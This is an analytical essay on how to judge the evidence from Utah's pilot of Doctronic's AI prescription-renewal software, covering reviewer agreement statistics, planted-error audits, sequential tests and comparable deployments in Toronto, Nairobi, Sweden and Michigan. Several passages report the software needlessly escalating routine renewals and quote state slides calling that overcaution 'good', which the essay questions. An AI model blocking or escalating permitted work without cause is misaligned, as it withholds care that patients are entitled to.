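Two good physicians can read the same file and reach different decisions. For example, a man might take a blood-pressure tablet that requires a yearly kidney test and have had his last test 13 months ago. One physician might renew the prescription for 30 days and tell him to get the test, while another might want the result before renewing. There may be no medical fact that settles which of them is right, so whoever scores the software has to choose a reference standard, which is the answer that will be counted as correct.

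Even an expert panel is an imperfect standard. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, an AI system raised alerts about 77 prescriptions, and pharmacists accepted 66 of the alerts, or 86%. Only 62 of the alerts, or 81%, were valid according to the panel's original answers, by which the pharmacists had accepted five false alerts and dismissed one true one. The panel then re-examined some prescriptions it had classed as appropriate and changed its verdict on three. If all three were among the five "false" alerts, the share of valid alerts rises to 84%.

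Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. Anyone who counted every rejection as an AI error would have badly underrated the AI.

The raw agreement rate between two reviewers tends to look high when nearly every case is an approval, because people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose two physicians read the same 250 approvals, with these results:

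| | Second physician approves | Second physician objects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 232 | 8 |
| First physician objects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 234 of the 250 files, or 93.6%. But each objects to ten files, and only two of those are the same. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for chance agreement with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

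Each physician approves 96% of files. If their decisions were independent, both would approve 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of files and both would object to 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, so they would agree on 92.32% by chance. Their observed agreement is 93.6%, which gives a kappa of (93.6 − 92.32) / (100 − 92.32), or 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two physicians barely agree about which approvals are bad.

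Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common errors are. If two physicians independently each catch 80% of wrong approvals and object to 2% of sound ones, their kappa is 0.22 when 1% of approvals are wrong and 0.63 when half are wrong, although their skill is the same. A low kappa in a batch with few errors therefore does not prove that the reviewers are poor. Publishing the four counts would be more informative. In the example, they show that both physicians objected to only two of the 18 files that drew an objection from at least one of them.

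In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to calculate the true rate of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test, and their correction works for reviewers too. If physicians object to a share q of approvals, catch a share s of the wrong ones and object to a share f of the sound ones, the true error rate is (q − f) / (s − f). For example, if they object to 4% of all approvals and catch 70% of the wrong ones, the true error rate is 5.7% if they never object to sound approvals, 2.9% if they object to 2% of them, and zero if they object to 4%. An agreement rate of 96% is therefore compatible with all three error rates, even before allowing for chance.

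Doctronic had a second physician review the first one's objections, which gives some idea of f. But reviewing the objections alone can only lower the count of errors. To find errors the first physician missed, the second would also have to read a random sample of the approvals the first had passed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A reviewer who decides before seeing the software's answer cannot be swayed by it in that first decision, but it is uncertain whether this improves her final one. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first answer. It cites another in which veterinary radiologists did worse that way because they rarely revised their first answer. The paper's own experiment, with 50 pharmacists, measured how trust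 changed, not how many errors the pharmacists caught. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician.

These researchers mostly studied how a person and an AI can reach the best decision together. Reviewing a first batch of renewals is also meant to measure the AI, and the veterinary radiologists' stubbornness was useful for that because the measurement relies on the reviewer's independent answer. She can still see the software's answer afterwards and change the decision if it reveals something she missed. There is therefore a strong case for using blind review to measure the software, even though the evidence that it improves decisions is mixed. Blind review is also practical for renewals, where the answer is mostly yes or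 no, but it would not expose mistakes that the software made in questioning the patient.

Blind review might also weaken the prevalence effect. If physicians read approvals and escalations together without knowing which is which, they will see many requests that they ought to stop. Based on Doctronic's early figures, justified escalations would make up nearly a fifth of the cases. This might keep reviewers alert, but only if the escalated cases resemble the wrongly approved ones. Chen and Howe describe a baggage experiment in which water bottles appeared in 44% of bags and guns in 1%, and the frequent bottles did not help people find the guns.

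A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss the same wrong approvals, as they are likely to do. If two physicians each catch 70% of wrong approvals and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%, and the bound for 250 clean cases falls from 1.7% to 1.3%. Suppose instead that 60% of wrong approvals are obvious enough for every physician to catch, and that each physician independently has a one-in-four chance of catching each of the rest. One physician still catches 70%, but two catch only 77.5%, and the bound falls only to 1.5%. Wolfe's group found something like this in the laboratory, where a searcher tended to miss the targets that a partner had missed.

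Two independent readings allow a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If one physician finds six wrong approvals and the other finds five, with three in common, the second caught half of the first's six. If she also caught half of all the wrong approvals, there were ten. Together they found eight, leaving two that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number of missed errors is probably higher, because physicians tend to miss the same hard cases, and the estimate is very imprecise with counts this small.

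Planted errors are the only direct way to measure sensitivity. Evans and colleagues showed that researchers can run such a test inside a real service without the professionals noticing, and proposed it as a routine audit. The 14 radiologists had consented beforehand, and the planted cases carried fictitious names and never led to an official report. A company could do the same with renewals if it kept the fakes from reaching a pharmacy. It would have to add them slowly, because twenty planted errors in a batch of 250 would push the share of wrong approvals above 7%, and the physicians might then be more alert than they would be at a genuine error rate of 1%.

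There is less evidence that planted errors make reviewers better. Chen and Howe compared two arrangements with about the same workload, using volunteers who searched images for letters or blurred discs. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, but the researchers planted targets in 44% of all images. The volunteers with planted targets spotted more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target without clearly becoming better at telling whether one was there. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a clinical trial, though reviewers' greater willingness to object has some value for protecting patients.

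A randomised trial supports the use of warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of three other language models' ratings. They scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both the benchmark figure and the lights, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the error, and a green light on a wrong approval could make a physician less careful than no light would.

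Evidence that more time per case helps reviewers catch errors is weak. In the laboratory work that Chen and Howe review, forcing people to search for longer did not reduce their misses on hard searches. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias occurred about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although time pressure made the resulting misjudgements larger. Reviews must become too short at some point, but requiring five minutes per file would not ensure that the physician checked the right things. Showing the bottle photograph, the database record and the date of the last blood test side by side might help more, because it would make the approval easier to verify.

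The best evidence on who should pay the reviewers comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the state assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-tested some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of pay, and a physician with a licence to lose may be harder to influence than a pollution auditor. But Doctronic's reviewers work for the company whose product they are grading, and the Utah office could assign reviewers and pay them from a fee on the company without changing anything patients see.

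### When oversight lends credibility to a flawed system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that weak review can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Officials can then justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by citing a safeguard that does not work. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the reviewer rather than the agency that chose the system or its vendor. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public approval.

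Utah's officials cited the physicians' review to the medical licensing board as a reason not to suspend the pilot, which is roughly the use of review that worries him. The review would be a strong reason if the physicians caught nearly every wrong approval, but none of the seven benchmarks in the agreement measures how many they catch.

A reviewer who catches a third of the errors still protects more patients than no reviewer, which is a good reason to keep the review once the software is running. Green's objection, however, concerns the decision to launch. Suppose the software wrongly approves 3% of renewals, and the state would have rejected it without physician review. If the physicians stop a third of those errors, 2% of renewals are still wrongly approved. Because the review made the launch possible, it has exposed patients to these remaining errors, unless their own doctors would have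 made as many mistakes.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers put people into automated decisions for many reasons besides catching errors, such as having someone to hold responsible or treating the person affected with dignity. A physician who misses most wrong approvals could still be accountable to a patient who was harmed. On this view, a policy should state what the human is there to do and be judged by whether the human does it. Utah gave patient safety as the reason for its first batch, so the relevant test for that batch is still how many errors the physicians catch.

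Green's argument is weakest against a temporary review that tests its reviewers. If a company plants errors from the first week and publishes how many its reviewers catch, it supplies the kind of evidence that he says agencies fail to demand. If the reviewers catch only a third, the state learns this while it can still halt the pilot, and before it relies on a clean batch to let the software act alone.

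## What deployments under human review have found

In May 2026, Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software escalated the remaining 28% of requests to telehealth appointments with a person. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

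The state had led people to expect closer agreement. In January, Melanie Hall, a spokesperson for the commerce department, told Axios (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026) that Doctronic's data showed its software's recommendations matching doctors' in more than 99% of cases. She was probably referring to the company's urgent-care study, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) says had impressed her department. In that study, a language model compared treatment plans for new complaints. When physicians judged actual renewals, the disagreement rate was 9%, compared with under 1% in the earlier data. The earlier figure was a poor forecast, though the software may not have got any worse, since both the task and the judge had changed.

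### How many cases lie behind the percentages

Published accounts of the data sheet don't give the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and Origo stresses that it is limited. The state should have the count, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report how many acceptances and denials its physicians reviewed.

The smallest number of cases that fits all the percentages in the data sheet is 46, assuming that each is an ordinary rounded share of cases. A share that rounds to 69% requires at least 13 escalations, with physicians endorsing nine of them. If 13 escalations were 28% of all cases, the software approved 33 or 34 requests. With 33 approvals, the first physician's agreement in 30 would round to 91%, and endorsement by either physician in 32 would round to 97%.

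The percentages don't set an upper limit on the number of cases. However, the pilot was still in Phase One when the results came out, and the original rule allowed it to advance once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions. This suggests that the count was below 250 or not far above it, although the state could also have held the pilot back. The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for the smallest possible total and for 250 cases.

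| Published rate | Interval with 46 cases | Interval with 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal: 72% | 57% to 84% | 66% to 77% |
| First physician agrees with the renewal: 91% | 76% to 98% | 86% to 95% |
| Either physician agrees with the renewal: 97% | 84% to 99.9% | 94% to 99% |
| Physician agrees with the escalation: 69% | 39% to 91% | 56% to 79% |

With 46 cases, the 97% would depend on a single renewal that neither physician endorsed. A second such renewal would have lowered the figure to 94%. The intervals also assume independent cases, which is optimistic because many patients returned for a second or third prescription.

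Even 46 cases would be enough to cast doubt on Hall's figure. If physicians objected to only 1% of renewals, the chance of three or more objections in 33 would be about 0.4%. Small batches are useful for exposing claims that are badly wrong, but much less useful for deciding whether the true agreement rate is 88% or 94%.

### Easy requests and hard ones

The 91% figure also depends on how many of the requests were easy. Multiplying the published percentages together gives the following counts per 100 requests.

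| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Software escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Physicians would have renewed about 74 of the 100 requests based on the information in the file, so software that approved every request would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. Doctronic's software did much better, with 91% agreement, but that figure is less impressive when compared with this baseline than it looks on its own.

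The second column matters more for safety. Physicians wanted more information in about 26 of the 100 requests, and the software recommended renewal in 6.5 of those. By the first physician's judgment, the software approved a quarter of the requests that should have gone to a person. With 250 cases, the 95% interval for that share would be 15% to 37%. The share falls to about 10% if only the approvals that neither physician endorsed are counted as errors.

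This calculation uses the same data as the 91% but measures something more useful, how often the software stops when a physician thinks it should. The state could publish that figure every month without collecting new data. The share of these patients whom the software would have harmed could be well below a quarter, or even below a tenth, because a physician who asks for a recent laboratory result may find that it is normal.

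The software leaned towards caution overall, but it also often made the opposite error. By the first physician's judgement, it escalated needlessly in 8.7 of every 100 requests and approved prematurely in 6.5. The state's data sheet calls over-caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board describe the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". That caution is less reassuring than it first seems, because escalating one patient's request needlessly did not ensure that the software escalated another's when it needed to.

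### Why the 97% could only go up

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and reported the 97% without the 91%. The higher figure is easy to mistake for accuracy. It comes from a procedure in which a second physician reviewed only the approvals that the first had objected to. If the second physician sided with the software, the case counted as endorsed; otherwise the objection stood. Nobody rechecked the approvals that the first physician had accepted, so the second review could only raise the endorsement rate.

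The second physician endorsed about two thirds of the disputed renewals, which raised the total from 91% to 97%. If a third and a fourth physician had each endorsed two thirds of the renewals still in dispute, the total would have risen to 99% and then 99.7%, with no change in the software's decisions.

Suppose instead that the second physician had read every approval and, like the first, objected to 9% of them. Both would have objected to 3%, and the second would have objected to another 6% that the first had passed, so both would have endorsed only 85% of the renewals. With the same software and the same two physicians, the state could have reported a headline figure of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether it counted renewals that both endorsed, that the first endorsed or that at least one endorsed.

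None of those three figures is an accuracy rate. Measuring accuracy would require finding out which renewals were actually safe, for example from a laboratory test that the first physician requested or a check on the patient some weeks later. The 97% also covers only what a physician could judge from the information the software had gathered.

The state interprets the gap between 91% and 97% as normal variation among doctors. In most of the disputed cases, the second physician disagreed with the first one's request for more information, and the state claims in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is plausible, since the two equally cautious physicians in the example would agree with each other on 88% of approvals, slightly less than the 91% on which the first agreed with the software. But the published second readings cannot establish it,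 because they cover only disputed cases, in which the two physicians agreed only about a third of the time. Measuring ordinary agreement would require two physicians to read the same random set of files without seeing each other's verdicts.

Even if the claim is right, the software could agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still make much worse mistakes. Two physicians may differ over whether a kidney test from 13 months ago is recent enough, and the patient will probably be fine either way. The software might agree with physicians on every case of that sort but occasionally renew a drug for a woman who has just said she is pregnant. None of the early disagreements was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", which is some evidence against such serious mistakes, but the ratings came from Doctronic itself.

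### The company's physicians and the outside review

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases in the published data. They objected to about one renewal in 11 and also criticised the software for excessive caution. Physicians may be strict because their licences are at stake or lenient because their employer wants to move to the next phase, and it is impossible to tell from the data which incentive was stronger.

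According to Fierce Healthcare, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has begun an independent review. The state's slides list both an independent third-party evaluation and third-party validation of the reported data. Validation could mean only confirming that 91% of the records contain a physician's agreement. Evaluating the software would require outside physicians to reread files, and the most valuable to reread would be the approvals that Doctronic's physicians accepted.

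If the batch had 250 cases, the first physicians passed about 164 approvals. If outside physicians read all 164 and passed every one, the upper confidence bound on the share of approvals that such readers would stop would be 1.8%. If the data sheet covers only 46 cases, the number of approvals would fall to 30 and the bound would rise to 9.5%. The outside readers should not know what the first physician decided, and should also read some disputed cases so that they cannot assume a colleague approved every file. The published accounts do not include results from the independent review.

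The absence of reported serious incidents is weaker evidence than the physicians' reviews. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported one, about three months into the pilot, it had received only two monthly reports. For an injury to be reported, somebody also has to connect it with a renewal. If a patient bleeds because of a blood thinner, emergency department staff may not know that software renewed the prescription, and may have no reason to tell the state if they do. The patient's family might not think to complain to the office either.

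These results did not satisfy the doctors who had criticized the pilot. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to Utah's licensing board expressing concern about the pilot and asking the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce had already invited the board's members, in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), to review the rates of agreement and escalation as they became available.

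### Still in Phase One in December 2026

According to the public record, physicians in December 2026 were still reading every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Origo described that requirement as current in October, and HealthDay's 4 November account of the pilot mentioned no change of phase. This is somewhat uncertain because the amended rule lets each medication group advance separately, and one group could do so without an announcement about the whole pilot.

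Low volume would explain the long first phase, but so would caution by the state. If pharmacies had filled fewer than 250 prescriptions in the first five months, the average was below 50 a month. At that pace, completing nine groups of 250 would take at least 45 months. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that approved companies get one to three years. Use would have to grow considerably for every group to be completed in that time.

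The pilot therefore has no published results from renewals that took effect without a physician's approval. Other deployments have used designs that answer some of the questions these reviews leave open.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a medical AI runs on real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with the decisions the clinicians made as usual. The AI therefore can't harm anyone in the trial or influence the decisions it is compared with.

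In *The Silent Trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues report on a model they developed at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on the original data, but only 0.50 when the team ran it silently on new patients. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

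The new infants differed from those in the original data in their spread of ages and in how often the obstructed kidney was on each side, and their images came in a different format. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent cases.

Reviewing 250 cases might well have revealed that the first model was useless, since a drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is large. But if clinicians had seen its predictions first, some would have followed them, making the model look better than it was. The silent design removes that influence. It can also run for as long as the team likes, because nobody has to wait for a reviewer and no patient's care depends on the result.

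A silent trial for prescription renewals could run through a clinic that already handles refill requests. Patients would answer the software's questions, and the clinic would then decide on each renewal without seeing the software's recommendation. In 10,000 requests, a fault that occurred once in 1,000 would appear about ten times. Clinics make these decisions anyway, so the extra work would mainly be settling disagreements between the clinic and the software. In Doctronic's early data, the software and physician differed on about 15% of requests. At that rate, the trial would produce about 1,500 disagreements.

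The other 8,500 cases would not all be right, since the clinic could make the same mistake as the software. A silent trial also does not test how people behave once the AI has an effect. As in Utah's first batch, patients have little reason to mislead software that cannot act alone, and physicians who have never seen the software's advice cannot have come to trust it too much.

### A staged rollout in Nairobi

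Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, published results in 2025 from a deployment in which people's use of the AI changed over time. The software, AI Consult, has the opposite role to Doctronic's in Utah. A clinician sees the patient and makes the decisions, while the software reads the record during the visit and warns of possible mistakes with a green, yellow or red signal. Penda developed it using an OpenAI model, and people from both organisations wrote the study.

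*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI decision support software and others did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The improvement came some time after Penda switched the software on. At first, clinicians in both groups finished about 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red signal (for the group without access, the software computed the signal but did not show it). Penda then encouraged its staff to use the tool, with help from colleagues and feedback on how often they resolved the warnings. The share of visits that ended with a red signal fell to about 20% among clinicians with access and stayed near its original level in the other group.

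A review of the first 250 visits would have measured the software before clinicians had learned to use it and might have concluded that it had no effect. Only a longer deployment with a comparison group could show the later change and separate it from other changes at the clinics. In Utah, the quality of review could instead decline over time, because physicians who read the first renewals carefully may read the thousandth less carefully. A batch that ends early would miss that decline.

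A clinician remained in charge of every visit in the Nairobi study, so its results are not evidence that an AI can safely decide alone. The study also found no clear difference in whether patients later felt better. Fewer errors should eventually help patients, but it is hard to show that better ratings from independent physicians lead to better health, even with tens of thousands of visits.

### Two years of follow-up in Sweden

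The Swedish mammography trial MASAI went further and counted the cancers that screening had missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading without AI or to a reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the places the AI had marked as suspicious.

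*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a safety analysis planned for when about 80,000 women had taken part. The investigators had decided beforehand that screening with AI must find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women to count as safe. It found 6.1 per 1,000, and radiologists' readings fell by 44%.

Finding more tumours did not yet prove that the new method missed fewer cancers, because some of the extra tumours could be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The stronger test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published those results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

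| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the 2023 safety analysis | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found by screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Women in the 2026 analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

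The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial tested whether AI would raise the rate by more than 20%, and the whole interval lies below that limit. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

A batch of 250 women could not have answered this question. At the rates in the trial, screening would have found cancer in one or two of them, and there would have been a 68% chance of no interval cancers. Even if the AI had doubled the usual rate of interval cancers, there would have been a 41% chance of seeing none. Reading the 250 mammograms more carefully would have helped only in part, because some interval cancers are not visible at screening and are found when the women fall ill.

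Likewise, someone has to follow the patient to find a harmful renewal that looks sound in the file. Utah could assign eligible patients at random to software renewal or ordinary renewal, then compare their later hospital admissions. For example, if 3% of patients on blood thinners had a serious bleed each year under ordinary care, a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. A pilot that may be handling fewer than 50 renewals a month could hardly enroll that many, but a trial of this size might be possible once several states allowed the practice.

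The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. By then, a company that updated its software every few months would be selling a quite different product. The trial also tested only a system in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so its results don't support letting the AI clear women on its own.

### What Michigan found after the decisions took effect

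Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide fraud cases on its own, and people checked the decisions only after the penalties had gone out. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It followed rules written by its designers, so it was not AI in the current sense, but it decided individual cases as an AI decision system does. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and looked for signs of fraud.

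Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) explains how honest people were accused of fraud. If an employer reported a worker's pay for a quarter, the software could spread it evenly over the weeks in that quarter. A man who had worked in January, lost his job and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned wages while claiming. MiDAS sent him a questionnaire, often to an online account he had stopped checking when his benefits ended, and gave him ten days to reply. If he did not answer, the software found him guilty of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the amount in dispute.

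The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015. An early review of 22,427 of them found that 93% did not involve fraud. In 2017, after a wider review, the agency put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and at 44% for 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. Across both sets, the state had wrongly accused about 44,000 people.

A first batch of 250 would have been more than enough to expose an error rate like that. Even reviewers who caught only a third of the wrong findings would have had about a one in 4,000 chance of seeing no errors in 25 cases. But they would have needed to know what had really happened, and the file might have misled them. It contained wages that seemed to overlap with benefits and a questionnaire that the claimant had ignored. A reviewer who checked only whether the finding followed from the file could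 have agreed with it.

The 44% figure suggests that this was a real danger. Human involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations, perhaps because staff were working from the same bad information. The comparison with 85% does not prove that staff halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have handled different kinds. The later reviewers had a different task from staff doing routine checks, because by then claimants had appealed, lawyers had sued, and the agency had reason to doubt the rules as well as the individual findings.

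Reviewing tens of thousands of past findings also identified the people whom the agency had wronged, which no first batch can do. The state could then reverse the findings and refund money. For many of these people, this came years too late, after the state had taken their wages or tax refunds.

Utah's reviewers are in a better position than Michigan's staff because they can ask a patient for a laboratory result and stop the prescription until it arrives. Yet the data sheet's most favourable figure, 97%, is the share of renewals that a physician found appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Many of Michigan's false accusations could also have seemed appropriate to a reviewer who relied on the information its system had gathered.

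## Evidence for expanding, restricting or stopping

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that once physicians had reviewed 250 of Doctronic's prescriptions in a drug class, the software would handle later renewals in that class on its own. Pharmacies could fill 250 renewals without anyone finding out whether the software is safe, because the count only sets when officials look at the results. To make the review a test, officials should also decide which results would keep physicians reading every case. They should do this before they see any results, because after months of waiting both they and the company will find it easy to explain away a disappointing figure.

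The table lists the evidence an official would need before ending the review. The last column shows what Doctronic provides under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or has provided since.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals, graded by severity | One fatal mistake outweighs many missing blood tests | Doctronic's own risk ratings of disagreements |
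| Upper confidence bound on wrong approvals | A small batch can look clean by luck | Counts from which the office could calculate one |
| Results by drug and type of patient | A good average can hide a dangerous group | Patient groups planned for later |
| Quality of escalations | The software has to stop when a person should decide | Physicians' agreement rate on refusals |
| Complaints | Patients notice faults that are invisible in the file | Every complaint Doctronic receives |
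| Outcomes after the decision | A renewal that looks sound can still injure someone | Harm that Doctronic happens to learn of |

The evidence on outcomes is the weakest. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in May its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the AI depends on what patients tell it, and that they may leave out part of their history by accident or on purpose. To find harm that the file doesn't show, Doctronic could telephone a random sample of patients a month after their renewals and ask whether they had been to hospital or whether another doctor had stopped the drug. A few hundred short calls would cost little and would find some of the harm that nobody complains about.

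### What a 95% pass mark lets through

To pass its test, Nolla, the acne company, must reach at least 95% agreement over its first 100 patients, with no missed hard stops. If each patient counts as one decision, it can have at most five disagreements.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

The test is good at rejecting software that physicians disagree with one time in ten, but it also rejects decent software fairly often. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. Software with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail the test by chance about one time in five.

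Software that passes with five disagreements in 100 cases could have a true agreement rate as low as about 90%, because the upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is 10.2%. To show 95% agreement with 95% confidence, Nolla could have no more than one disagreement in the 100 cases, and software with a true agreement rate of 98% would meet that standard only 40% of the time. A regulator who wants more certainty therefore has to require a larger batch, because a stricter pass mark on 100 cases would fail good software most of the time.

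Because Nolla has two reviewers, the rule has to specify how to combine their readings. Suppose each physician independently objects to 4% of prescriptions. If one objection is enough to count as a disagreement, the agreement rate is about 92% and the software will probably fail. If both physicians have to object, the rate is 99.8% and the software will almost certainly pass.

The requirement of no missed hard stops is stricter, but 100 patients may not test it. If 2% of patients are pregnant, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 include none, and the software would then meet the requirement for pregnancy without assessing any pregnant patients. Even if no serious event occurs in 100 patients, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Few people would accept a rate near that for a cream that treats spots.

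### Looking at the results more than once

Officials who receive monthly reports will look at the results many times, and each look adds another chance of a decision based on luck. Suppose Nolla could apply to advance after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 patients, as soon as agreement reached 95%. Software with a true agreement rate of 90% would then pass about 45% of the time instead of 6%. Most of the increase comes from the first look, because it is not unusual for such software to have at most one disagreement in 20 cases.

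Checking results frequently can also end good pilots. If an official halted a pilot the first time agreement fell below 95%, software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have a 12% chance of being halted after the first 20 patients. Officials should keep checking, because they may need to act quickly, but they need a stopping rule that requires stronger evidence when there are few cases.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, devised a sequential test for American military inspection during the Second World War. Applied to software, the test compares, after every case, the probability of the results so far if the software is bad with their probability if it is good. For example, a reviewer could define 3% wrong approvals as bad and 1% as good, and accept a 5% risk of passing bad software and a 5% risk of stopping good software.

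The ratio of the two probabilities starts at 1. A wrong approval is three times as likely at the bad rate, so each one multiplies the ratio by 3. A sound approval is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so each one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The software is stopped when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19, and passes when the ratio falls to 1/19, or 0.0526. After 145 sound approvals in a row, the ratio is 0.0519 and the software passes.

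| Wrong approvals found | Software passes at case | Software stops if the latest error comes by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | — |
| 1 | 200 | — |
| 2 | 254 | — |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |
| 5 | 419 | 129 |

Two errors never stop the software, even if they are the first two cases, because the ratio is then only 9. A third error within the first 20 cases stops it, as does a fourth within the first 75. By Wald's approximations, software with a 1% error rate needs about 290 cases on average, and software with a 3% rate about 200. A plan with a fixed number of cases and the same risks would need about 520.

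The sequential test suits a first batch because it ends early when the answer is clear. Software that makes wrong approvals 0.5% of the time has a 48% chance of passing at case 145. Software with a rate of about 1.8%, halfway between the rates the test treats as good and bad, takes the longest, at nearly 400 cases on average. The rule should therefore include a limit, such as 500 cases, after which software that has neither passed nor been stopped stays under full review.

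Wald's test gives much less protection if physicians miss errors. If they catch only half of the wrong approvals, software with a 3% wrong-approval rate passes about 73% of the time instead of 5%.

### When one error is enough

The test also treats all wrong approvals alike, which makes it unsuitable for the worst ones. Suppose a regulator would tolerate one potentially fatal approval in 100,000. If the software met that standard, the chance of finding any in the first 250 cases would be 0.25%. Finding even one is therefore strong evidence that the software does not meet the standard. The lower confidence bound on the rate would be about 1 in 4,900, roughly 20 times what the regulator would tolerate.

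Software is also likely to repeat its mistakes. A tired physician who overlooks a pregnancy may never do so again, but software that overlooks one because its questions are faulty may also overlook the next. Until engineers find the cause, nobody knows how many patients the fault will affect.

A needless pause does much less harm than a second fatal mistake. The software can keep running while physicians go back to reading every case and engineers look for the fault, so patients wait only a little longer for their pills. Even if the software has to stop completely, many patients can still get their medication for a while. A Utah rule, cited in a policy memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's authorisation, either as a 30-day supply or in the quantity last dispensed.

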